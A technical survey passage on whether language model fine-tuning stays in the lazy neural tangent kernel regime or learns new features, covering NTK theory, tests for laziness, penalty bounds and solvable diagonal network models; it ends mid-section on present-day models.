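# Whether language model fine-tuning stays in the lazy kernel regime or learns new features

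## The two regimes and how they are told apart

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned from one body of data and trains it further, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers describe the effect of this change in two ways. In the *lazy regime*, also known as the kernel regime, the output stays close to a linear function of the weight change, so training resembles fitting a linear model whose features are set by the starting weights. In the *feature-learning regime*, or rich regime, training alters the internal representations that the network computes on the way to its output. Theorists have documented both regimes in networks trained from scratch. It is less settled which one a pretrained language model enters during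 fine-tuning, and the answer affects how well anyone can predict the outcome.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave the right name but continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, answered in two sentences.

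*Post-training*, the usual name for everything that follows pretraining, combines several kinds of fine-tuning. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example inputs paired with outputs, typically an instruction and a good response. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred, and makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate reward model, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO), as *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines it, trains directly on a static dataset of pairs. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. SFT provides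 a target at every token, while the common RLVR algorithms provide one score for a whole answer.

Any of these can update all the weights, which is *full fine-tuning*, or only a small added set. The most popular way to train a small added set is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one, so that the product has low rank. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the product is zero at first and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and an addition of rank one or two could be enough where the full matrix had rank 12,288. Rank counts the directions in which a matrix changes and doesn't limit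 how far it moves along them, so a low-rank update is not necessarily small or lazy.

### The linearized model and its kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the pretrained weights. To keep the formulas short, let the output be a single number, such as the score of one candidate token. The first-order Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights is

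f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output on x changes as each weight changes. The right-hand side is the *linearized model*. It is linear in the weights, but as *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) notes, it is still a highly non-linear function of the input.

The *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, comes directly out of this expansion. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients:

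K₀(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Two inputs are similar in this sense when the weight changes that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. The *empirical* NTK, or eNTK, is the kernel computed for an actual finite network at particular weights, usually the pretrained weights when studying fine-tuning.

Three lines show why the kernel matters. Let η be the learning rate and gᵢ the slope of the loss with respect to the output on training example i. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by

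θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −η Σᵢ gᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θₜ).

For a small step, the output on any input x, including one that never appeared in training, then changes by

f(x; θₜ₊₁) − f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) = −η Σᵢ gᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₜ is the kernel at the current weights. If the kernel never moves, Kₜ equals K₀ throughout, and adding up all the steps gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ aᵢ K₀(x, xᵢ).

That last line has the form of a kernel regression. The prediction on a new input is the pretrained prediction plus a weighted sum over the training examples, in which examples more similar to the new input count for more. Training determines only the coefficients aᵢ, and everything else can be computed before the first step. With a squared-error loss, the coefficients can also be found by solving a system of linear equations.

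Training is in the feature-learning regime when this description fails. If the kernel changes substantially during training, the third line no longer follows from the second, and the starting gradients cannot explain the result of training. The link to internal representations is easiest to see in the last layer. The gradient of the output with respect to that layer's weights is the vector of hidden activations that feeds into it, so when those activations change, that part of the gradient changes too.

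The small-step approximation in the second line holds for practically any network if the learning rate is low enough, so it cannot separate the regimes. Every run also looks lazy at the very start. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses "lazy" only for the less expected case in which the network and its linearized model stay close until training stops.

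### Width, scale and the first proofs

The kernel description began as a theorem about infinitely wide networks. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied fully connected networks with independent Gaussian initial weights, where the signal into each layer is divided by the square root of the previous layer's width. They proved that, as the hidden layers widen without limit, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant during training. For a squared-error loss, they also showed that the error splits into components, one per eigenfunction of the kernel, and that the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. Individual hidden activations barely change in this limit, but their many small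 changes together still contribute to learning.

Readers could take from this that big networks are lazy because they are big. Chizat and colleagues showed that width was not the real cause. For a squared-error loss their criterion for laziness is that

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

should be much smaller than one, where f₀ is the initial output, y the target, Df the first derivative of the output with respect to the weights and D²f the second. The formula becomes intuitive once it is split in two. The ratio ‖f₀ − y‖ / ‖Df‖ is roughly the distance the weights must travel to reach the target, and ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖ is the fractional change in the gradient per unit of distance travelled. Their product estimates how much the gradient will have changed by the time the job is done. (A small κ guarantees laziness, but training can be lazy without it.)

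Multiplying the output by a constant α while keeping the initial error bounded makes κ fall as 1/α, so almost any model becomes lazy if its output scale is large enough, whatever its width. Conversely, a very wide network need not be lazy. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, dividing the summed output by √m leads to the lazy regime as m grows, but dividing it by m does not, even at infinite width. Chizat and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks for image recognition at increasing output scales and found that they performed worse as they became lazy. They concluded that laziness was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

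### A pretrained start

These results do not establish which regime fine-tuning is in, because a pretrained network does not start from random weights. The infinite-width proof relies on averaging over many independent random weights, but pretraining correlates the weights with one another and with the training text. Language models also normally train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update, whereas the standard kernel describes plain gradient descent.

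Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) built a theory for this case in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of randomness, they assumed that the new task resembles the pretraining task so closely that the initial error signal vanishes as the network widens. The pretrained model therefore begins near the target, which makes the factor ‖f₀ − y‖ in κ small. They also derived a kernel for the early stage of Adam by replacing one of the two gradients with its signs. They cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general late in training when batches are large.

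Starting from pretrained weights does not guarantee that fine-tuning stays lazy either. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network exactly and found both a lazy and a rich regime that build on what the network learned in pretraining. Which one it enters depends on the scale of the initial weights, including their relative scale across layers.

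"Lazy" is a slightly misleading word, because a fixed kernel can still be a very good one. Pretraining has already put features into the gradients, and lazy fine-tuning uses them without changing them. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) shows how much these features matter by comparing ordinary training with training of the linearized model on eight image-classification tasks. The experiments used CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match images with captions. When the smallest network started from random weights, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 48.5 percent and linearized training only 27.8 percent. From the pretrained weights, the two were very close in most cases.

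### Five tests for laziness

Researchers have used five kinds of measurement to decide which regime a fine-tuning run belongs to.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with the eNTK | Fit a kernel regression on the pretrained gradients and compare its accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning | The pretrained gradients suffice to solve the task |
| Training the linearized model | Train the Taylor expansion itself, in place of the network | The linearized model contains a good solution that training can find |
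| Post-hoc linearization | Insert the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearized model and compare the outputs | The weight change that actually took place acted almost linearly |
| Kernel drift | Compute the eNTK before and after ordinary fine-tuning | The gradient similarities between inputs hardly moved |
| Change in hidden activations | Run the same inputs through both versions of the network and compare a layer's activations | The internal representations hardly moved |

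Kernel regression and linearized training both replace ordinary fine-tuning with a different procedure. If either performs well, that shows the lazy regime can produce a good result, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning stayed in that regime. The remaining tests examine the ordinary run.

Malladi and colleagues note that matching accuracy from the eNTK is necessary for kernel behaviour but not sufficient. In one experiment, they trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort news items from the AG News dataset into four topics. With 16 training examples per topic, fine-tuning with Adam reached 84.0 percent accuracy and kernel regression reached 83.6 percent. Yet when they inserted the fine-tuned weights into the linearized model, it recovered less than half of the improvement in each of the five runs. They attribute this to the learning rate. A very small one would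 probably have solved the task in the lazy regime, but the rate chosen for the best accuracy was larger and led to more complex dynamics.

The CLIP experiments separate linearized training from post-hoc linearization in the same way. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the fine-tuned weights lost much of their accuracy when inserted into the linearized model, so ordinary fine-tuning had not been lazy. Training the linearized model directly recovered most of the lost accuracy. The same contrast appeared when they added the weight changes from all eight tasks to make a single multi-task model. For the smallest network, average accuracy was 71.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 57.1 percent with post-hoc linearization and 76.5 percent with linearized training. The last two used the same linearized model and differed only in the weights inserted into it.

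A failure of linearized training also needs careful interpretation, because the cause may be the optimizer rather than the tangent space. Achille and colleagues, working on image classifiers, found that a straightforward linearized model had a median error 47 percent higher than ordinary fine-tuning. They then replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error, changed the activation function and rescaled the gradient updates to suit the fixed curvature of the problem, which reduced the gap to 12 percent. Another obstacle is that linearization doubles the computation in both training and use, according to *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026).

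Post-hoc linearization is the test that comes closest to the definition of the lazy regime, but its result depends on the metric. Malladi and colleagues tested whether the linearized model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions to those of the linearized model. Lazy training should produce a small divergence, but so would a fine-tuning run that hardly changed the predictions, because the linearized model would then only have to reproduce the pretrained one. The divergence is therefore most informative when compared with the divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models. A very large value is also hard to interpret,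 because the outputs of a linearized network lack the normalization that keeps ordinary outputs bounded and can easily grow large, as Achille and colleagues observed.

The result of a kernel drift test also depends on the chosen threshold. Malladi and colleagues counted the kernel as fixed if its entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size. That is generous, since an entry can more than double and still pass, and they say they chose the cut-offs by hand for ease of presentation. The loose threshold helps explain why, with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI) passed the drift test in every run but failed post-hoc linearization in every run. Another reason is that the kernel contains only inner products. If the gradients of all the inputs rotate together, the kernel does not change,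 even though the old gradients no longer describe the network.

Nguyen and colleagues find the few directions along which a layer's hidden activations vary most, before and after training, and compute the average angle between the two sets. They also measure how much the strength of variation changed. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) used the same kind of angle and found that SFT at a low learning rate keeps a model's features closer to the pretrained ones than SFT at a high rate, which agrees with the explanation for AG News. These measures work well for comparing runs but are less useful for judging a single run, because there is no theoretical threshold for how many degrees of rotation count as feature learning. They can also stay the same even when activations change. For example, if two inputs exchange their activations, the directions and strengths of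 variation are unchanged.

Passing the kernel regression test is therefore weak evidence on its own about what fine-tuning did. The case for the lazy regime is strongest when post-hoc linearization succeeds on a measure that accounts for the size of the change, and the kernel also remains stable.

### Linear in parameters, linear in time

Recent work on RLVR uses "linear" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with laziness. A run is *linear in parameters* if the output changes in proportion to the weight change, as the lazy regime requires. It is *linear in time* if the weights or outputs change in proportion to the number of training steps. Neither property implies the other, as one-weight models show.

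In a first example, the output equals the weight, f = w. This model is its own linearization, so it is fully lazy. Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting at w = 0 with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, brings w to 0.65 after 10 steps, 0.88 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. Although the output is exactly linear in the weight, its path over time is a curve that flattens out.

For the opposite case, let the output be f = w², starting at w = 1, with a target of 100. Each step changes the weight by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the loss, which is roughly how Adam behaves early in training. The weight grows linearly in time and reaches 3 after 100 steps, but the run is far from lazy. By then the true output is 9, while the linearized model gives 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, and the kernel, here the square of the gradient, has grown from 4 to 36.

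Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report linearity in time in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They fitted a straight line to the successive values of each weight during RLVR, and for over 70 percent of weights the line explained more than 0.7 of the variance (R²). For SFT on the same base model, the typical R² was about 0.4. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also followed straight lines in RLVR. The pattern survived a tenfold increase in the learning rate and held even for weights that had changed by more than 5 percent, so small updates were not the main cause. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) similarly fits a near-linear path over training steps along one dominant direction for each weight matrix, but notes rival work in which that path need not be straight.

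These regularities are useful, but they are not a test for laziness. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of the straight paths that involves the kernel regime, but it assumes laziness and so is not evidence for it. An R² of 0.7 is also a loose standard of straightness, because a straight line fitted to the first 30 steps of the flattening curve in the f = w example has an R² of about 0.86.

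### What hangs on the answer

If fine-tuning is lazy, much of its outcome can be worked out from the pretrained gradients before or without training. Achille and colleagues use this to estimate, without retraining, how a model's prediction on a test input would change if one training example had been missing. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use the spread of the eNTK's eigenvalues at the pretrained weights to anticipate how well LoRA will perform. They encourage laziness rather than assume it, by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They prove a bound on how far the network can then stray from its linearized model, and note that too strong a penalty may hurt performance. Such forecasts are not justified in the feature-learning regime, because the gradients change during training.

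The regime also bears on whether post-training happens in stages. Networks trained from scratch sometimes go through a *stagewise transition*, a period of little change followed by a rapid change in behaviour or internal structure at an identifiable point. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) starts from several theoretical accounts that describe grokking as a delayed move from lazy training to feature learning. A fine-tuning run that stays in the lazy regime cannot make that move, and with a fixed kernel each component of the error decays at its own steady rate. On that reasoning, stages like those of pretraining should be rare in lazy fine-tuning, and a developer who compared the model before and after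 would have less reason to worry about a sudden change in between.

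## Theory of fine-tuning all the weights from a pretrained start

Under Chizat and colleagues' criterion, fine-tuning is lazy if the gradient hardly changes over the distance the weights must move. A pretrained network can meet this criterion because it starts very close to the target, because a penalty keeps its weights near their starting values, or because a large output layer turns small internal changes into large changes in output. Theorists have analyzed each of these cases, as well as one in which a pretrained network keeps learning features. Their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the network at the start of fine-tuning.

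### Two conditions for kernel behaviour

Malladi and colleagues use the name *kernel behaviour* for lazy fine-tuning and define it by two conditions. *Linearization* requires each training step to change the output by about as much as the current gradient predicts:

f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

*Fixed features* requires the gradient to stay close to where it began:

∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀).

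"Features" here means gradients, not hidden activations. Linearization holds in practically any network if the steps are small enough, so the regimes differ in whether the features stay fixed.

Malladi and colleagues make "approximately equal" precise by considering a series of ever wider networks. For a transformer, the width n is the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token. Features count as fixed if, as n grows, the squared change in the gradient for every weight matrix becomes negligible relative to the largest squared gradient at the start. For linearization, they divide both sides by the largest initial error signal before taking the limit, because otherwise a network whose output hardly changed would meet the condition trivially.

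### Natural tasks and the role of the prompt

The error signal g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. With cross-entropy loss, the slope for the correct answer is the probability the model gives that answer minus one, so g = −0.02 at a probability of 0.98 and g = −0.5 at a probability of 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, every weight update is proportional to g, so the weights hardly change when the model is already nearly right.

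Malladi and colleagues call a task *natural* if g tends to zero on every example as the pretrained network grows wider, so that an infinitely wide network would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task meets both conditions of kernel behaviour for a broad class of architectures, including transformers, provided that the output neither diverges nor stops changing as the width grows.

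Whether a task is natural depends on how the researcher presents it. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a researcher can append "It was" and a blank to each review, then compare the probabilities that the model gives to "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. This makes the task a special case of pretraining, and a wider pretrained model should be better at it. Alternatively, the researcher can replace the model's word-predicting layer with a classifier head that has random weights. A random head produces arbitrary answers however good the features beneath it are, so g starts far from zero at any width and the task cannot be natural. A clumsy prompt can fail for a similar reason, since the model must fill a blank unlike anything in pretraining.

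A three-layer linear network shows why a small g leads to laziness. Let f(x) = v · WUx, with v frozen. If the first step changes W by ΔW and U by ΔU, the output changes by

v · ΔW U x + v · W ΔU x + v · ΔW ΔU x.

The linearized model contains the first two terms and omits the last. Since ΔW and ΔU are each proportional to g, the last term is proportional to g² and the others only to g. During pretraining g is large and all three terms matter, which is why the network learns features. At the start of fine-tuning on a natural task, g is close to zero and the last term is negligible. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the last term shrinks by a factor of 25 relative to the other two.

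The general proof uses the same idea. Reducing g by some power of the width has the same effect as reducing the learning rate by that power, and earlier work on infinitely wide networks had shown that such a reduction moves a network from feature learning into the kernel regime. The result depends entirely on the natural-task assumption. Without it, fine-tuning is no different from more pretraining in this theory, so Malladi and colleagues note that a network that learned features in pretraining would not show kernel behaviour in fine-tuning.

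They tried to check this assumption by comparing two sizes of RoBERTa, with widths of 768 and 1,024, on nine tasks with two labels each. The average size of g fell with width on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, and a model that gave both labels even odds would have 0.5. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate width, and the results give only weak support for an assumption about a limit. Eight of their 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning, but the initial errors were so large that the vanishing of g may not be the reason.

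### A kernel for early Adam training

Malladi and colleagues' kernel for Adam rests on how the optimizer behaves early in training. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Early in training, with a small learning rate, the gradients that enter these averages are nearly identical, so the ratio is close to plus or minus one. Each weight then moves by the learning rate η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For a step on a single example xₜ, the sign of the loss gradient is the sign of g times the sign of ∇f. If the network also shows kernel behaviour, the change in output is

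f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ −η sign(gₜ) K(x, xₜ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀)).

Swapping the two inputs changes the value of this kernel, which makes the usual kernel regression awkward. Malladi and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients.

The formula no longer includes the size of the error. Under plain gradient descent, a model that is nearly right takes small steps, but under sign updates its steps stay the same size however small its error, so the argument from natural tasks no longer works by itself. To restore it, Malladi and colleagues assume that the learning rate drops between pretraining and fine-tuning in proportion to the largest initial error. They point out that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are indeed lower in practice. Still, laziness under Adam depends partly on the choice of learning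 rate, and on AG News, the learning rate with the best accuracy can be too high for training to stay lazy.

The sign-based kernel also has a limited range. Littwin and Yang showed that no kernel describes Adam in general, and the sign-based derivation shows part of the reason. A kernel formula requires a separate contribution from each example, but when a batch has several examples, Adam responds to the sign of their summed gradients, which does not split that way. The sign-based kernel therefore shows that early Adam training can be lazy, but gives no reason to extend that description to a long post-training run.

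### A penalty that holds the weights in place

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not ask whether the pretrained model already solves the task. Their penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights is

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where λ sets its strength. They apply it only when moving back toward θ₀ would not raise the original loss, so that training still makes progress. Ordinary weight decay is different, because it pulls the weights toward zero.

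Their bounds contain three constants. E is the size of the initial error ‖f₀ − y‖ over the training set. L is the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of movement in the weights, and L′ is the corresponding rate for the gradient. Both rates need to hold only within some radius r of the pretrained weights. With squared-error loss, gradient descent and a constant λ, the distance moved by time t satisfies

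‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ.

However long training lasts, the fraction never exceeds 1/λ, which is 2 when λ is 0.5. As λ goes to zero, the fraction tends to t and the bound becomes 2LEt, which grows for as long as training continues. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an unpenalized network stays near its starting point.

A further theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of the linearized model after the same training time:

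‖f − f_lin‖ ≤ 2L²E · (4L′E/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the first bracket grows without limit and the second shrinks toward zero, but their product approaches 4L²L′E²t². Without the penalty, the bound is therefore finite but grows with the square of training time. It also holds only while the weights stay within the radius r, which is guaranteed up to t = r/(2LE). A penalty of at least 2LE/r keeps the weights within that radius throughout training.

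At the other extreme, when λ is very large, the bound becomes 2L²Et, which still grows with time. For t below 1/(2L′E), it is larger than the bound with no penalty. In theory, the penalty therefore gives a bound that holds for the whole run and grows more slowly, but it does not guarantee a gap close to zero. In the paper's experiments, stronger penalties generally narrowed the gap, with little loss of accuracy unless the penalty was very strong.

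A developer can use the penalty to keep fine-tuning near the lazy regime, but this does not show that ordinary fine-tuning, where λ is zero, is lazy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found no linearization. They also argue that fine-tuned models often stay near their pretrained weights even without the penalty. But how far the weights can move before the network leaves the lazy regime depends on L′, the rate at which the gradient changes, and in a strongly curved region even a short move can be too far.

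### Early stopping without a natural task

Developers often fine-tune for only two to five passes over the data. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) try to explain why so little training is enough. They treat fine-tuning as regression on noisy values of a true function. In the lazy regime, the error components with small kernel eigenvalues shrink last, and fitting them mostly means fitting noise, so stopping early avoids much of the noise while keeping what the model has learned of the true function.

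Their stopping rule uses the eigenvalues of the kernel on the training inputs, the noise level, and the distance between the pretrained function and the target function. They prove that, for a wide enough network stopped at the right time, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. If the eigenvalues fall off quickly, learning needs fewer examples.

This argument needs the network to be lazy, so they first prove that it is. The fine-tuned network equals its linearization around the pretrained weights plus an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the width of the layers. Quadrupling the width thus halves the bound on the error. They do not need the pretrained model to solve the task already. Its average squared error per example only has to stay bounded as the dataset grows. In place of a natural task, they assume that

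- the difference between the pretrained and the target function is a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples;
- the kernel matrix on those examples has full rank;
- the data stay within fixed bounds, the noise has thin tails and the activation function is smooth;
- the pretrained model itself began from random Gaussian weights.

The proof also divides attention scores by the dimension of each attention head, where the conventional transformer divides by its square root.

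The apparent conflict with Malladi and colleagues, who hold that fine-tuning without a natural task inherits the feature learning of pretraining, seems to arise because the two results concern different kinds of pretraining. In Sun and Raskutti's limit, the kernel depends on the network's structure and not on its pretraining data. This means that pretraining is lazy, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning is lazy too. Malladi and colleagues consider it unlikely that gradients stay fixed throughout the pretraining of a real model. The CLIP experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues support this view, because linearized training did far better from pretrained weights than from random ones, so pretraining must have changed the kernel. The early-stopping theory removes one doubtful assumption but apparently introduces another, that pretraining data does not alter the kernel.

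### The size of the classifier head

In *linear probing then fine-tuning*, the developer first trains a new classifier head while the rest of the network stays frozen, and then trains all the weights. Full fine-tuning therefore starts with a trained head instead of a random one. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) used the tangent kernel to explain why this method disturbs the pretrained features less than direct fine-tuning does.

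Write the network as f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the vector of features, V the weight matrix of the head and b a constant vector. The kernel splits into two parts:

K(x, x′) = (φ(x) · φ(x′) + 1) I + V Θ(x, x′) Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and Θ is the tangent kernel of the features alone. The first part comes from training the head, and the second from training the features. V appears twice in the second part, but only once in the formula for how far the features themselves move. Doubling V therefore doubles the movement of the features at each step but quadruples its effect on the scores. The scores reach their targets sooner, and the features have moved less by the time they do. Put simply, raising a score by 1 takes a feature change of 1 when the head has a weight of 1, and a change of only 0.1 when it has a weight of 10.

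Linear probing tends to enlarge the head, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Tomihari and Sato found that the head grew during probing, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, but by far the most during probing. Probing also brings the predictions closer to the labels, so g is already smaller when full training begins. A good prompt has a similar effect. A larger head can make the predicted probabilities less reliable, but rescaling the scores afterwards corrects this.

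The derivation assumes that fine-tuning behaves like one pass over the data in the lazy regime, so it cannot show that this is true. Under that assumption, it explains how far the features move, which they can do in the lazy regime as long as the gradients hardly change. The derivation also complicates the comparison between prompts and classifier heads in the experiments of Malladi and colleagues. They started their runs with a new head from a linear probe, so they did not test the random head that their theory rules out.

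### Four regimes in a solvable network

Anguita and colleagues chose a network simple enough to follow through both pretraining and fine-tuning without assuming that either is lazy. A *diagonal linear network* multiplies each coordinate of the input by a coefficient β and adds up the results. Each coefficient comes from two layers of weights, w and v, with separate pathways for positive and negative contributions:

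β = w⁺v⁺ − w⁻v⁻.

The output is linear in the input but not in the weights, so the network can be lazy or rich. A single coordinate with a target of β = 1 shows the difference. If all four weights start at 10, β starts at zero, and gradient descent with very small steps reaches the target by moving the weights to about 10.025 and 9.975. The kernel, here the sum of the squared weights, stays at about 400, so training is lazy. If all four start at 0.1, the positive pair must grow to about 1, and the kernel rises about fiftyfold, from 0.04 to about 2, so training is rich.

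Anguita and colleagues train the network on one task until the error is zero. They keep what the first layer has learned, reset the second layer to a chosen value γ, and balance the two pathways so that the output is zero again before training on a second task. Besides γ, two properties of the weights before pretraining matter. The *absolute scale*, c = w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻, is their overall size. The *relative scale*, s = (w⁺w⁻ − v⁺v⁻)/c, runs from −1, where the second layer holds all the weight, to 1, where the first layer does.

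When there are more input coordinates than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. The central theorem identifies the one that training reaches. It minimizes a sum of penalties, one per coordinate, and the shape of each penalty depends on

m = 2c(1 + s)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ²,

where β_pre is the coefficient from pretraining. If a new coefficient β is small compared with m, its penalty is about β²/2m. A squared penalty spreads the solution over many coordinates, as lazy training does. If β is large compared with m, the penalty is nearly proportional to |β|, which favours a solution with a few large coefficients and is characteristic of rich training. And because m grows with β_pre, a coordinate that mattered in pretraining is usually cheaper to use again. Different values of c, s and γ lead to four regimes.

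| Regime | Where it arises | Solution it favours | Task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | s near −1 and γ near 0 | A few large coefficients on any coordinates | New task uses different coordinates from pretraining |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | c near 0 and s near 1 | Many small coefficients, mainly on coordinates that pretraining used | New task uses the same coordinates |
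| Lazy, pretraining-independent | c or γ very large | Many small coefficients on any coordinates | None of the three tasks compared |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate values | Fewer coefficients, with a preference for those that pretraining used | New task uses only some of the same coordinates |

The relative scale of the layers has the least obvious effect. If the second layer starts out dominant, the first layer is still small after pretraining. Resetting the second layer then removes most of the network's weight, and the first layer has to grow, so fine-tuning is rich. If the first layer dominates, it is already large when fine-tuning begins, and training is lazier. The relative scale doesn't affect which function the network learns in pretraining, so two networks can give identical answers after pretraining and still enter different regimes in fine-tuning. If something similar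 is true of language models, a pretrained model's behaviour would not be enough to predict its fine-tuning regime.

Learning new features also trades off against reusing old ones. Anguita and colleagues measure richness by an order between 2 (a squared penalty) and 1 (a proportional penalty), and reuse by a number between 0 (no reuse) and −1 (a penalty inversely proportional to the pretrained coefficient). They prove that the two numbers always add up to at least 1, so no network can reach the ideal of 1 for richness and −1 for reuse.

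With their simulation settings of c = 0.001 and γ = 0, the formulas give an order for a typical coordinate that pretraining used of 1.96 when s is 0.9, 1.89 when s is 0 and 1.43 when s is −0.9. For a coordinate that pretraining left at zero, the order is about 1.14 when s is 0. At s = 0, the same run is thus nearly lazy in its use of old features and nearly rich in its use of new ones, a difference that can be missed if the whole run is labeled "lazy" or "rich".

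### Checks on ResNets and Transformers

To test whether the same scales matter in practical networks, Anguita and colleagues trained the standard image classifier ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining, which corresponds to a negative relative scale, improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Increasing the scale of all the weights reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was intermediate. Smaller early layers also improved accuracy on a different dataset, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and with Adam and weight decay, though the benefit was slightly weaker in the last case.

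The researchers also examined the activations. In the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, fine-tuning should compress the representation into fewer dimensions, and the remaining dimensions should stay aligned with the pretrained ones. The last layer of the ResNet showed this pattern as they reduced each scale. This is evidence of the predicted kind of feature learning, but it is less direct than post-hoc linearization or a measurement of kernel drift, and they did not control how many features the two tasks shared.

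Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on a Transformer with one hidden layer. They pretrained it for a million steps on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on nine moduli: the original three, three that share prime factors with them and three that do not. (The fine-tuning task is addition in the paper's text but multiplication in a figure caption.) Over 25 random seeds, a smaller initial embedding layer generally led to lower validation error, and the moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. The direction agrees with the theory, but validation error does not show whether the features changed.

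### Which assumptions fit a present-day language model

A random head is one obstacle to lazy training, but it is now largely absent because SFT, preference training and RLVR normally keep the pretrained word-predicting layer. The main exception is a reward model, to which developers often attach a new scoring layer.

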